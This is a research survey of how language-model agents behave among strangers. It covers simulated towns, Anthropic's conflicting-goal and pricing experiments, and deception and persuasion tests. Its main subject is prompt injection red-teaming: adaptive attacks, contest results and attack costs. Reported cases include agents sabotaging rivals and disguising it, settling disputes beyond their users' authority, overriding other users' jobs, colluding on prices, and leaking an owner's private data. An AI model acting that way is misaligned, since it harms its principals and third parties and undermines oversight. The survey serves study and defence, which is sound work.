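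The change among the Grok agents is much larger. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the influence of a mostly law-abiding majority, but the three Grok agents in the mixed town also had a different mix of roles from the ten in the Grok town. In the Grok town, the violence began when Blackbox punched Anchor, Anchor hit back, and Flora joined in with threats and theft. Anchor had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", if necessary through physical confrontation. In the mixed town, Gemini agents played Anchor and Flora. Blackbox was still a Grok agent, with instructions to take what it could, and it committed nine of the ten violations by Grok agents.

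A fairer comparison would follow the same three roles in both towns. Roles cannot explain everything, since the risk researcher broke rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok and 0.07% on Claude. The partners may have mattered too, because retaliation continues only if someone retaliates in return. To separate the effects of instructions and partners, an experimenter would have to vary one at a time, as Anthropic did with goals when it gave agents conflicting instructions.

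With ten agents per town, one unusual agent can change the result for a whole model. Akkil and colleagues ran each setup several times and say the towns always turned out broadly the same, but they published figures from only one run of each. The company built the platform, chose which runs to report and classified the outcomes itself. It also used cheaper versions of each developer's models, and newer models have since superseded all of them. The paper presents its findings as illustrations of what can happen over long periods, not as causal claims about the models, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

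### The case against toy games

Cecilia Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that cooperation in simulated dilemmas is weak evidence of how agents will behave in the real world. The foundation has itself supported this kind of testing, as a co-sponsor of the Concordia contest.

Part of the argument is that simple games are too unlike real encounters, while in complicated ones it is hard to tell whether an agent is cooperative or just good at reasoning. The maze is very simple, but this does little to weaken its main finding, because both agents want the same thing and any failure must therefore be a failure to coordinate. Davidson and colleagues expect larger losses in more complex work, such as two coding agents that each see half the files. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Emergence World is more complicated, which makes its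 agents' motives hard to identify. Kade may have stolen from Flora for revenge, for credits, or because it was playing its risk-taking role.

Tilli also points out that irrelevant changes in wording can change what language models do. In GovSim, for example, the fishing, grazing and pollution scenarios have the same underlying mathematics, but the models did better at fishing than at the other two. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because it involves one quantity instead of two. Either way, a score from one version of the game did not carry over to another. In Emergence World, the wording may have encouraged crime. The arson tool's description limited its use to characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which an agent could easily take as an invitation to play such a character.

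A related problem is that a model may repeat what it has read about familiar games. The prisoner's dilemma and the overuse of shared resources appear in many textbooks, so this objection applies to GovSim and Concordia's reality show, but hardly to randomly generated mazes.

Tilli's next objection is that agents with poor strategic skills may appear to cooperate by accident. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), which tested 41 models, shows how this can happen. Several small models looked generous in a game where the result depends on the smallest contribution, because they contributed almost the maximum. But they also took almost the maximum in a game about a shared resource, which looks greedy. They seem to have chosen high numbers regardless of the game.

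The Concordia results are especially open to this objection, since the small model behind every agent sometimes failed to produce any relevant output. The objection is weaker for newer models. In the mixed town of Emergence World, the two Claude agents spent days on a joint research project, citing each other's papers and recording predictions to check later, so they could evidently pursue a goal. The GPT-5-mini agents that let themselves die show that not every model in 2026 could do so.

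However, agents with better strategic skills do not always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models, each in a group of ten copies working together, and found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its group's results. Groups of o3-mini agents achieved 50% of what perfect play would have, while groups of the more capable o3 achieved 17%.

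Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Tilli cites several 2025 studies of this, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Joe Needham and colleagues. The risk is greatest when a scenario looks nothing like agents' normal work, such as when they play fishermen or village elders. In Emergence World, the instructions told each agent that it lived in an "agent civilization". According to Emergence AI, Mira began testing whether its posts on the town billboard could influence the humans watching. An agent that knows it has an audience may behave better than usual, or more violently if it thinks the audience wants drama. Recognition matters less in the maze, where an agent has no obvious reason to fail on purpose. The objection probably applies at least as strongly to newer models, because a more capable model should find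 it easier to spot an artificial situation.

Tilli instead proposes measuring separate properties of agents, such as whether they keep commitments when doing so leaves them worse off, and finding out how each one affects an encounter. Researchers can test a single property in many ways, some of them hard to recognise as tests, and then use simulations to check the predictions. GovSim, for example, has already shown that groups managed their resource significantly better when Piatti and colleagues prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Tilli acknowledges that the approach could fail if researchers overlook or misdefine an important property.

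Simple games may still be useful for such measurements. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* links models' behaviour in six games to how well teams of those models do scientific work. The Concordia organisers also tried to predict results from separate skills. Before the contest, they labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Statistical models that used those labels, the setting, and whether the agent was in the majority or minority generally predicted scores better than the agent's past average did, but did worse for some agents.

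## Language-model agents with clashing goals and unreliable informants

Strangers may have instructions that contradict an agent's own and may pass on false information. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments on both problems, using agents built on its Claude models.

### Three agents and one program

In one experiment, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same Python program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for up to four hours.

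Anthropic calls the result a "turf war". The first disruptions were side effects of agents following their instructions, but every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents locked their rivals out of the shared machine, shut down their programs and disguised the interference. Each countermeasure gave the other agents real evidence of hostility.

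An episode could end by force, when one agent shut the others out, in passivity, when all but one gave up, or in a truce that all three accepted. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

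Some of the truces began with force. In several episodes with the two Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force more quickly.

A LessWrong post about the Anthropic study raises the question of whether Mythos 5's cooperation emerged by itself or came from deliberate training. The answer would help predict how Mythos 5 might treat strangers. If the model learned to make peace by practising with its own copies, it might stop doing so with a partner that takes advantage of it.

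### Truces at the users' expense

In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language ran the program fastest, and the losers handed the program over to the winner. In one case, the Rust agent proposed the contest after working out that Rust would probably win. One agent's written reasoning included a warning to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", meaning choosing the measurements that suited its own side.

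*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the study, argues that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded. Two of the three users lost what they had asked for because of a deal they had no part in.

The instructions were incompatible, so at least two users would have been disappointed however the conflict ended. The objection is that agents that hold a contest make the choice themselves, when they could leave it to people by asking for a human. If all three users work for one company that mainly wants a fast program, they might be happy with the result. If they work for different companies, the losing agents have given up something they had no authority to give up. For example, a café chain would probably be unhappy if its buying agent settled a dispute over the last sacks of coffee by letting a competitor have them.

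The 98% figure therefore measures how often the agents stopped fighting, which they could do without serving their principals well. It also doesn't show how often such conflicts occur, because, as the commentary points out, the researchers assigned the contradictory tasks and gave the agents full control of the shared machine. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the experiment, but gives no details.

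### Competing for a limited supply

Users probably compete for something scarce more often than they directly contradict each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this milder conflict with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In one of its four environments, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent run a list of jobs overnight. The jobs drew on a shared budget too small for all of them, and the agents could message each other.

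Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with 64% when a single Opus 5 agent served everyone. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

The agents could also cancel or shrink other users' jobs. On average, GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually had higher total scores than other episodes of the same scenario, so an evaluator who looked only at the group's total might prefer the agents that override strangers.

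Opus 5 agents were less respectful when they arranged group meals and trips. In each scenario, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 72% of episodes with Opus 5 teams, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. In 58%, an agent claimed something about a person without having seen any evidence for it. Opus 5 itself judged which claims were unsupported, and Paliskara and colleagues did not compare its judgements with people's.

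Many of the ignored requests had gone unread. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had the message in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of episodes. The researchers then reran failed Opus 5 episodes and blocked each order until the agent had read its messages. The agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. A user could mistake an unread request for one the agent deliberately disregarded, and the agents in the turf war made a similar mistake about each other.

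### A liar among the scouts and a dissenter in the group

Anthropic also tested whether agents could notice that an informant was lying. In each episode, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted programs called scouts. Each scout reported part of the truth, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable.

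Suppose three scouts say a road takes 30 minutes and a liar says 70, while another road takes 35. A listener that averages the four reports estimates 40 minutes for the first road and wrongly takes the second. A listener that has already caught the liar contradicting the others ignores its report and takes the first road. The researchers compared the models with both strategies. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62.

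A second test, known in psychology as a hidden profile, required the opposite skill. Four copies of a model had to choose between two options, for example when hiring someone or buying property. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also had facts of their own that should have changed the decision. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. The other models did worse than the 50% expected by chance because they followed the misleading evidence they shared. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed because the decisive facts either never came up or did not persuade the others. Anthropic notes that groups of people fail in the same way.

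The scout that disagrees with the rest is usually lying, so the listener should doubt it, but in the group test the agent that disagrees may be the only one with the decisive fact, so the others should believe it. A model that became more suspicious of everybody would probably do better with the scouts and worse in the group.

An agent can do well at both tests because the lying scout contradicts what others report about the same road, while the dissenter adds something the others had no chance to see. Mythos 5 had the best results in both, so it was probably doing more than applying a fixed level of suspicion.

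A liar could still avoid contradicting anyone by inventing facts that nobody else can check. For example, a seller might tell the café chain's agent that a flood has destroyed half the stock in its warehouse. Neither test included a liar like this, because the scouts' overlapping reports made their lies detectable and nobody in the groups had a reason to lie. People rely partly on institutions to deal with such claims. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness.

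### Persuasion after a refusal

The lying scout could not argue with the listener or try again after failing. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied more persistent deceivers in a simulated, simplified New York City. There, 150 navigators tried to reach their destinations while avoiding billboards, and 100 steerers tried to talk them into passing the billboards. The navigators could ask others for advice but were not told who was a steerer. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the researchers retrained both sides over ten rounds.

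The share of navigators that reached their destinations rose from 46.0% to 57.3% in the best round. In a different round, the safest, 70.7% still passed a billboard. The navigators rejected more than 90% of the steerers' suggestions at first, but 84.6% of the navigators that initially refused bad advice were eventually misled. A test that ended after the first suggestion would have made these agents look highly resistant.

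Repeated contact with steerers seems to explain much of the difference. Of the navigators that met one steerer, 56.6% ended up at a billboard, compared with 94.8% of those that had several such contacts. The most common failure was that navigators became confused by conflicting advice and lost track of their original plan.

These numbers probably overstate the steerers' influence. Sinha and colleagues count every visit to a billboard, including any that a navigator would have made without bad advice. An agent that wanders longer is also likely to come across more steerers and more billboards, even if the steerers have no effect on it. A larger model might keep to its plan better than Qwen3-4B did.

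### Agents that shop for their users

A shopping agent has to judge the claims of many strangers at once. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for a restaurant or a contractor, asked about prices and services, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price. A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements, so an agent that bought the wrong thing lost the money.

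When the search tool showed only the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search tool, agents chose worse when the list of results was longer. Increasing the results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

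All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. In such a market, a business gains more by answering quickly than by improving its price or quality. This habit also exposes the buyer to dishonest sellers, since an agent that accepts the first offer never collects the other reports that might contradict it.

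Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses use their descriptions to invent awards and reviews, spread false rumours of food poisoning at their competitors, or try prompt injection. Customers' agents running on Sonnet 4.5 were almost immune. When the agents ran on GPT-4o or on either of two small open models, the injected instructions often diverted all payments to the dishonest business.

The models in this study are more than a year old, so the exact rates are out of date. Also, neither side of the market learned from earlier purchases. The dishonest businesses could not rewrite a description that had failed, and customers could not warn each other about a business that had cheated them.

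### Sellers that match each other's prices

Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the group. In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers.

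Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs could also end up at the same price after undercutting each other until almost no profit remained. Collusion would keep the price well above that level, and other researchers have measured whether it stays there.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices depend on how a company sets up its agent, as well as on the model and its instructions. In the market they used, the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high when they played copies of themselves. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results and set a range of prices for many rounds at a time. When these agents played copies of themselves, prices fell towards the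 competitive level.

Mixing the two designs did not always restore competition. In some markets, one agent kept posting a high price while the other learned to price just below it, and both prices remained above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who inspects only an agent's model and instructions could miss what keeps prices high.

### The trouble with testing copies

The main limitation of Anthropic's experiments is that each group consisted of copies of one Claude model, whereas the company expects more variety in open settings. Copies may agree more easily on a truce or a price because they tend to reason alike.

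The agents sometimes even chose the same names. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their project branches exactly the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

This similarity did more damage when the agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they wrote programs that checked the queue 30 times a second, a plan that might have worked if only one agent had thought of it. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

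Copies do better when they can divide up the work. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, using a shared forum. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that searched assigned areas separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much text and could look anywhere. In the areas both methods covered, the two found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of text.

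The agents had more trouble when their work overlapped. In groups of 10 to 80, they spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Older models changed the same files and then abandoned many of the conflicting changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes into the finished program. Few conflicts can therefore mean that agents have stopped working together.

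*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), which examines whether sellers abuse weaknesses in reputation systems, runs every buyer and seller on GPT-4o so that differences between models do not obscure the effect of the market's rules. That is a good reason to use a single model, but researchers then need to test whether the results hold when agents run on different models.

Differences between pricing agents weaken collusion in some cases. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that two agents with long-term goals set prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one agent sought only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. It stayed almost the same, at 21%, when a larger model was paired with a smaller one, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

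Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from four developers in markets with four sellers and no communication. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. Each seller had an incentive to undercut the others, similar to the one in the prisoner's dilemma. If one seller cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, its profit would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 per round and each rival's would fall to 0.08.

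Lee measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers achieved. On this scale, 0% is the profit they would earn by competing, and 100% is a monopoly's profit. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

| Sellers in the market | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Four Claude agents | 79% |
| Four Gemini agents | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek agents | 24% |
| Four GPT agents | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude agents | 92% |
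| Two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents | 73% |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek agents | 33% |
| One of each | 2% |

In most of the runs behind GPT's negative figure, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, so the figure does not indicate low prices.

Across all the combinations, mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one agent of each kind looks much more competitive, but Lee tested seven mixtures, and the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for that number (p = 0.117).

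The effect of mixing depended on which models met. Gemini agents always opened at a price of 3.00 and tended to keep prices high across the market, although their partners often earned more by charging slightly less. GPT agents kept changing their prices, and markets that included them settled in at most 5 of their 20 runs, while every other market settled in at least 14.

Lee used the cheapest model from each developer and set its reasoning as low as possible, so stronger models may behave differently. But a developer who tested this Claude agent only against itself would have underestimated collusion in a market with Gemini agents and overestimated it in a market with DeepSeek agents.

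## Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The dishonest businesses in the simulated marketplace could not rewrite a description that had failed. Many security tests for agents have the same limitation. Testers collect prompt injections that have worked before, show them to the agent and report the share that succeed. The score measures how well the agent resists attacks that people wrote for other systems, often before this agent existed, rather than the new ones an adaptive attacker writes for it.

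*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares existing attacks with new ones on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then developed attacks for this model on some tasks and tried them on others. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments they were not designed for.

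For the same reason, defences can look much stronger than they are. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to each defence and had plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. In a contest with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

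Fixed lists of attacks are still useful because they let developers compare two versions of an agent on the same attacks, and any failure reveals a real weakness. But passing is weak evidence that an agent would withstand an attacker who keeps trying.

### One try and fifteen tries

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much attackers gain from persistence. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios. The defender had an ordinary job, such as reviewing code or answering support tickets. The attacker wrote part of the material that the defender read, saw the response and could try again, for up to 15 attempts in all. The defender had no memory of earlier attempts. Each of the nine pairings played every scenario five times, for a total of 945 contests.

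This is the share of contests that attackers had won by each round:

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A tester who stopped after one round would have given two of the models a perfect score. Attack success was still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues capped the test to save computing power.

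They also revised their scenarios partly so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which may have widened the gap. A smaller experiment gives better evidence that attackers benefit from learning and not just from more tries. Attackers that had 15 attempts and remembered the earlier ones won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers that had 15 attempts but no memory won none, although with so few contests their true success rate could be as high as 9.6%.

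Other targets fail after fewer attempts. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker's success rate against agents handling customer records rose from about 37% on its first attempt to over 85% within three attempts and nearly 100% after ten.

The result of a test also depends on which model attacks. Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 contests as attacker, and GPT-5.4 won 17. Together, the three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. However, they had three times as many contests, and Jain and colleagues counted two inputs as distinct unless they were exact duplicates, so some of the extra inputs may be the same idea in different words.

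Opus 4.6 and Gemini are weak in different scenarios, which the averages don't show. In a follow-up with 60 contests per defender in each scenario, Opus revealed an earlier user's secret in 30 contests and Gemini in 3. In another scenario, Gemini accepted a conference paper it should have rejected in 26 contests, and Opus never did. An attacker who knows which model an agent runs on can choose a task that model handles badly.

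Jain and colleagues also tried a simple defence, adding a paragraph about where text comes from to the defender's instructions and telling the defender to trust the main material over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, attackers' wins fell from 110 of 270 contests to 70. More than half of the improvement came from two scenarios, including the conference paper, where wins fell to zero. Attackers extracted the earlier user's secret in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph. In a small trial with harmless requests, the paragraph did not make the models less helpful.

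Memory also helped the defender, but just as unevenly. When the defender could see the earlier rounds, attackers won 17 of 54 contests, compared with 31 of 54 when it could not. A scenario about meeting notes accounted for 12 of the 14 fewer wins, and the result for the conference paper did not change. In an open setting, an attacker can often start a new conversation or return under a new name, so this protection depends on the agent's operator linking the attempts.

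All of these contests measured what the models wrote, because the defenders had no real tools to misuse. The totals also depend on the scoring rule. In the main experiment, the standard rule gives 108 wins, and alternative rules give between 97 and 152.

### Public competitions

Public competitions attract a larger and more varied group of attackers. The security company Gray Swan has hosted several, with sponsors including AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one.

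| | Spring 2025 contest | Contest published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Participants beat every model in both contests. In the later one, they succeeded in between 0.5% of attempts, against Claude Opus 4.5, and 8.5%, against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

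The number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants had not run out of working attacks when the contest ended. But they were not necessarily finding new weaknesses, since one participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

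Dziemian and colleagues made a fixed benchmark from 2,679 of the successful attacks and tested all the models on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the weakest model in the contest, but it resisted more of the benchmark attacks than two other models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would therefore have had a perfect score on a benchmark built only from attacks that beat Qwen3 VL.

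The contest rates do not measure how often attacks succeed in deployment. Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, while real attackers seldom have this information. But each attack had to work in a single message, so participants could not build on the agent's reply. Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound for single-message attacks.

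Contests also go out of date, because developers release new models and attackers learn new methods. Gray Swan relaunched its competition in October 2026 with a focus on agents and $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the café chain's buying agent deals with 300 test sellers and none of them cheats it. If the agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of a clean record would be

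0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A higher failure rate would make the clean record even less likely, so statisticians put the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of encounters. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the upper bound would be about 2.3%.

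The bound applies only to counterparts from the population tested. VentureBeat reports that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, withstood all 200 attack attempts in one coding setting, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the attack success rate. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

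Low failure rates also add up. An agent that fails in 0.5% of encounters will fail at least once in 1,000 independent encounters with probability

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

Repeated attacks on one agent are usually not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, which can be compared with what independent attempts would produce:

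| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Repeated attacks soon succeed in the weak ones and achieve little in the rest. This favors an agent that only does tasks it handles well, but an attacker who can choose the task will choose one the agent handles badly.

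Average failure differs from worst-case failure for the same reason. Suppose an agent always gives in to one of 100 strategies and always resists the other 99. Strangers who choose a strategy at random succeed 1% of the time. A test with 300 such strangers would find about three failures, and the developers might reasonably call the agent 99% reliable. An attacker who tries the strategies one by one in random order needs about 50 tries on average to find the one that works, and can then succeed every time.

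If only one strategy in 10,000 works, a test with 300 random strangers has a 97% chance of finding nothing. A person would probably also give up before finding the weakness, but an attacking program can make thousands of attempts. The successful attacks on KataGo came from this kind of search, after years of ordinary play had not revealed them.

An average can also mix trivial failures with serious ones. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, from sending an untrusted recipient a harmless email to running a malicious program. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 80% when CAISI made 25 attempts at each. Running the malicious program was one of the tasks with a high success rate, and it could enable many further attacks. For the café chain, an agent that often reveals the opening hours has a higher failure rate than one that occasionally reveals the bank details, but it is much safer.

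### Counterparts that influence what an agent learns

An agent that kept learning might be able to fix its weaknesses before an attacker could exploit them for long, as Tseng and colleagues suggested for Go programs. But a counterpart may then be able to influence what the agent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, studied whether one agent could influence how another learns. They used two agents built on Gemma 2, a small language model with 2 billion parameters, which played simple games of 20 rounds. One agent, an ordinary learner, adjusted its model after every game to earn more points, and treated the other player as a fixed part of its surroundings. The other, the shaper, adjusted its model only after every five games and saw a running count of how all the earlier rounds had gone. Training therefore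 rewarded the shaper for moves that earned it points later by changing how the learner played.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners both ended up defecting and scored 1 point each per round. A shaper instead taught the learner to play in a way the shaper could exploit. Shapers also succeeded in matching pennies and chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. In matching pennies, the learner gives up the safety of random play whenever it responds to a pattern its opponent has created.

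Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt and a more cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper led the learner towards better outcomes for both.

The experiment used a small model, games with two moves and a learner that retrained after every game. An agent whose model stays fixed while it works can't be influenced in exactly this way, but an agent that records its dealings and uses them to decide whom to trust may be open to something similar. For example, a seller could treat the agent well in ten small purchases so that it stops checking before a large one. A test the agent passed before those purchases would not cover the habits it picked up during them.

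### What an attack costs

Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence can fail, not how hard it is to break. But real attackers have budgets. A criminal who earns $50 from each hijacked agent will not spend $500 to hijack one. Even if developers cannot remove every weakness, they can measure the cost of a successful attack and try to raise it.

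Existing experiments allow rough estimates of the resources used per success. Jain and colleagues' main experiment used about 26,000 calls to language models and 104 hours of contest time for its 108 successes, or around 240 calls and just under an hour each. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants needed about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 against Opus 4.5. The organisers paid less than $5 in prize money per success, although that is a poor measure of what the participants' time was worth.

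Developers can increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment it tested. Anthropic's newer safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, which raises the attempts per success from about 12 to about 71. The Decoder reports that the success rate on a Gray Swan test that allows 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5.

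Better automation can lower the cost of attacks again. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. In scenarios from one of the public contests, the model found working attacks in more cases than human red-teamers had. Few criminals could afford that training, but anyone who obtained a comparable model would pay only to run it. OpenAI used the model to train GPT-5.6 to resist prompt injection, but Wallace and colleagues still consider robustness "far from solved".

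The cost of a first success can also overstate the cost of later ones, because an attacker can reuse what worked. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences, which worked again 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against other models. If an attack costs $200 to discover and 10 cents to use, and works two times out of three, an attacker with one victim pays about $200. With 1,000 victims whose agents run on the same model, the cost falls to about 35 cents per victim. If the developer fixes the weakness after ten victims, the cost is about $20 per victim.

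The attacker's costs therefore depend heavily on how soon someone notices the attack, and that person may not be the user. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it.

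## Trials with real people and real tools

Unlike the attack contests, live trials set no fixed targets. The organisers choose and host the agents, but the people who interact with them can try anything they think of. The tools are real, so a deleted file is gone and an email reaches someone's inbox. Such trials can turn up failures that no tester had listed, but they are a poor way to measure how often those failures happen.

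### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers used six agents and tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging channels, tools and a memory stored in files. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands without restriction and rewrite their own instructions.

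Each agent had an owner (its principal), who set it up and controlled its permissions. Anyone else who wrote to it was a non-owner (a counterpart), with no authority over it. The agent's instructions named its owner but gave it no reliable way to check that a message came from that person.

The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as it did not look harmful. One non-owner, who claimed to be short of time, got an agent named Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number from its owner's email, but sent the whole email, including the number, when asked for the email instead.

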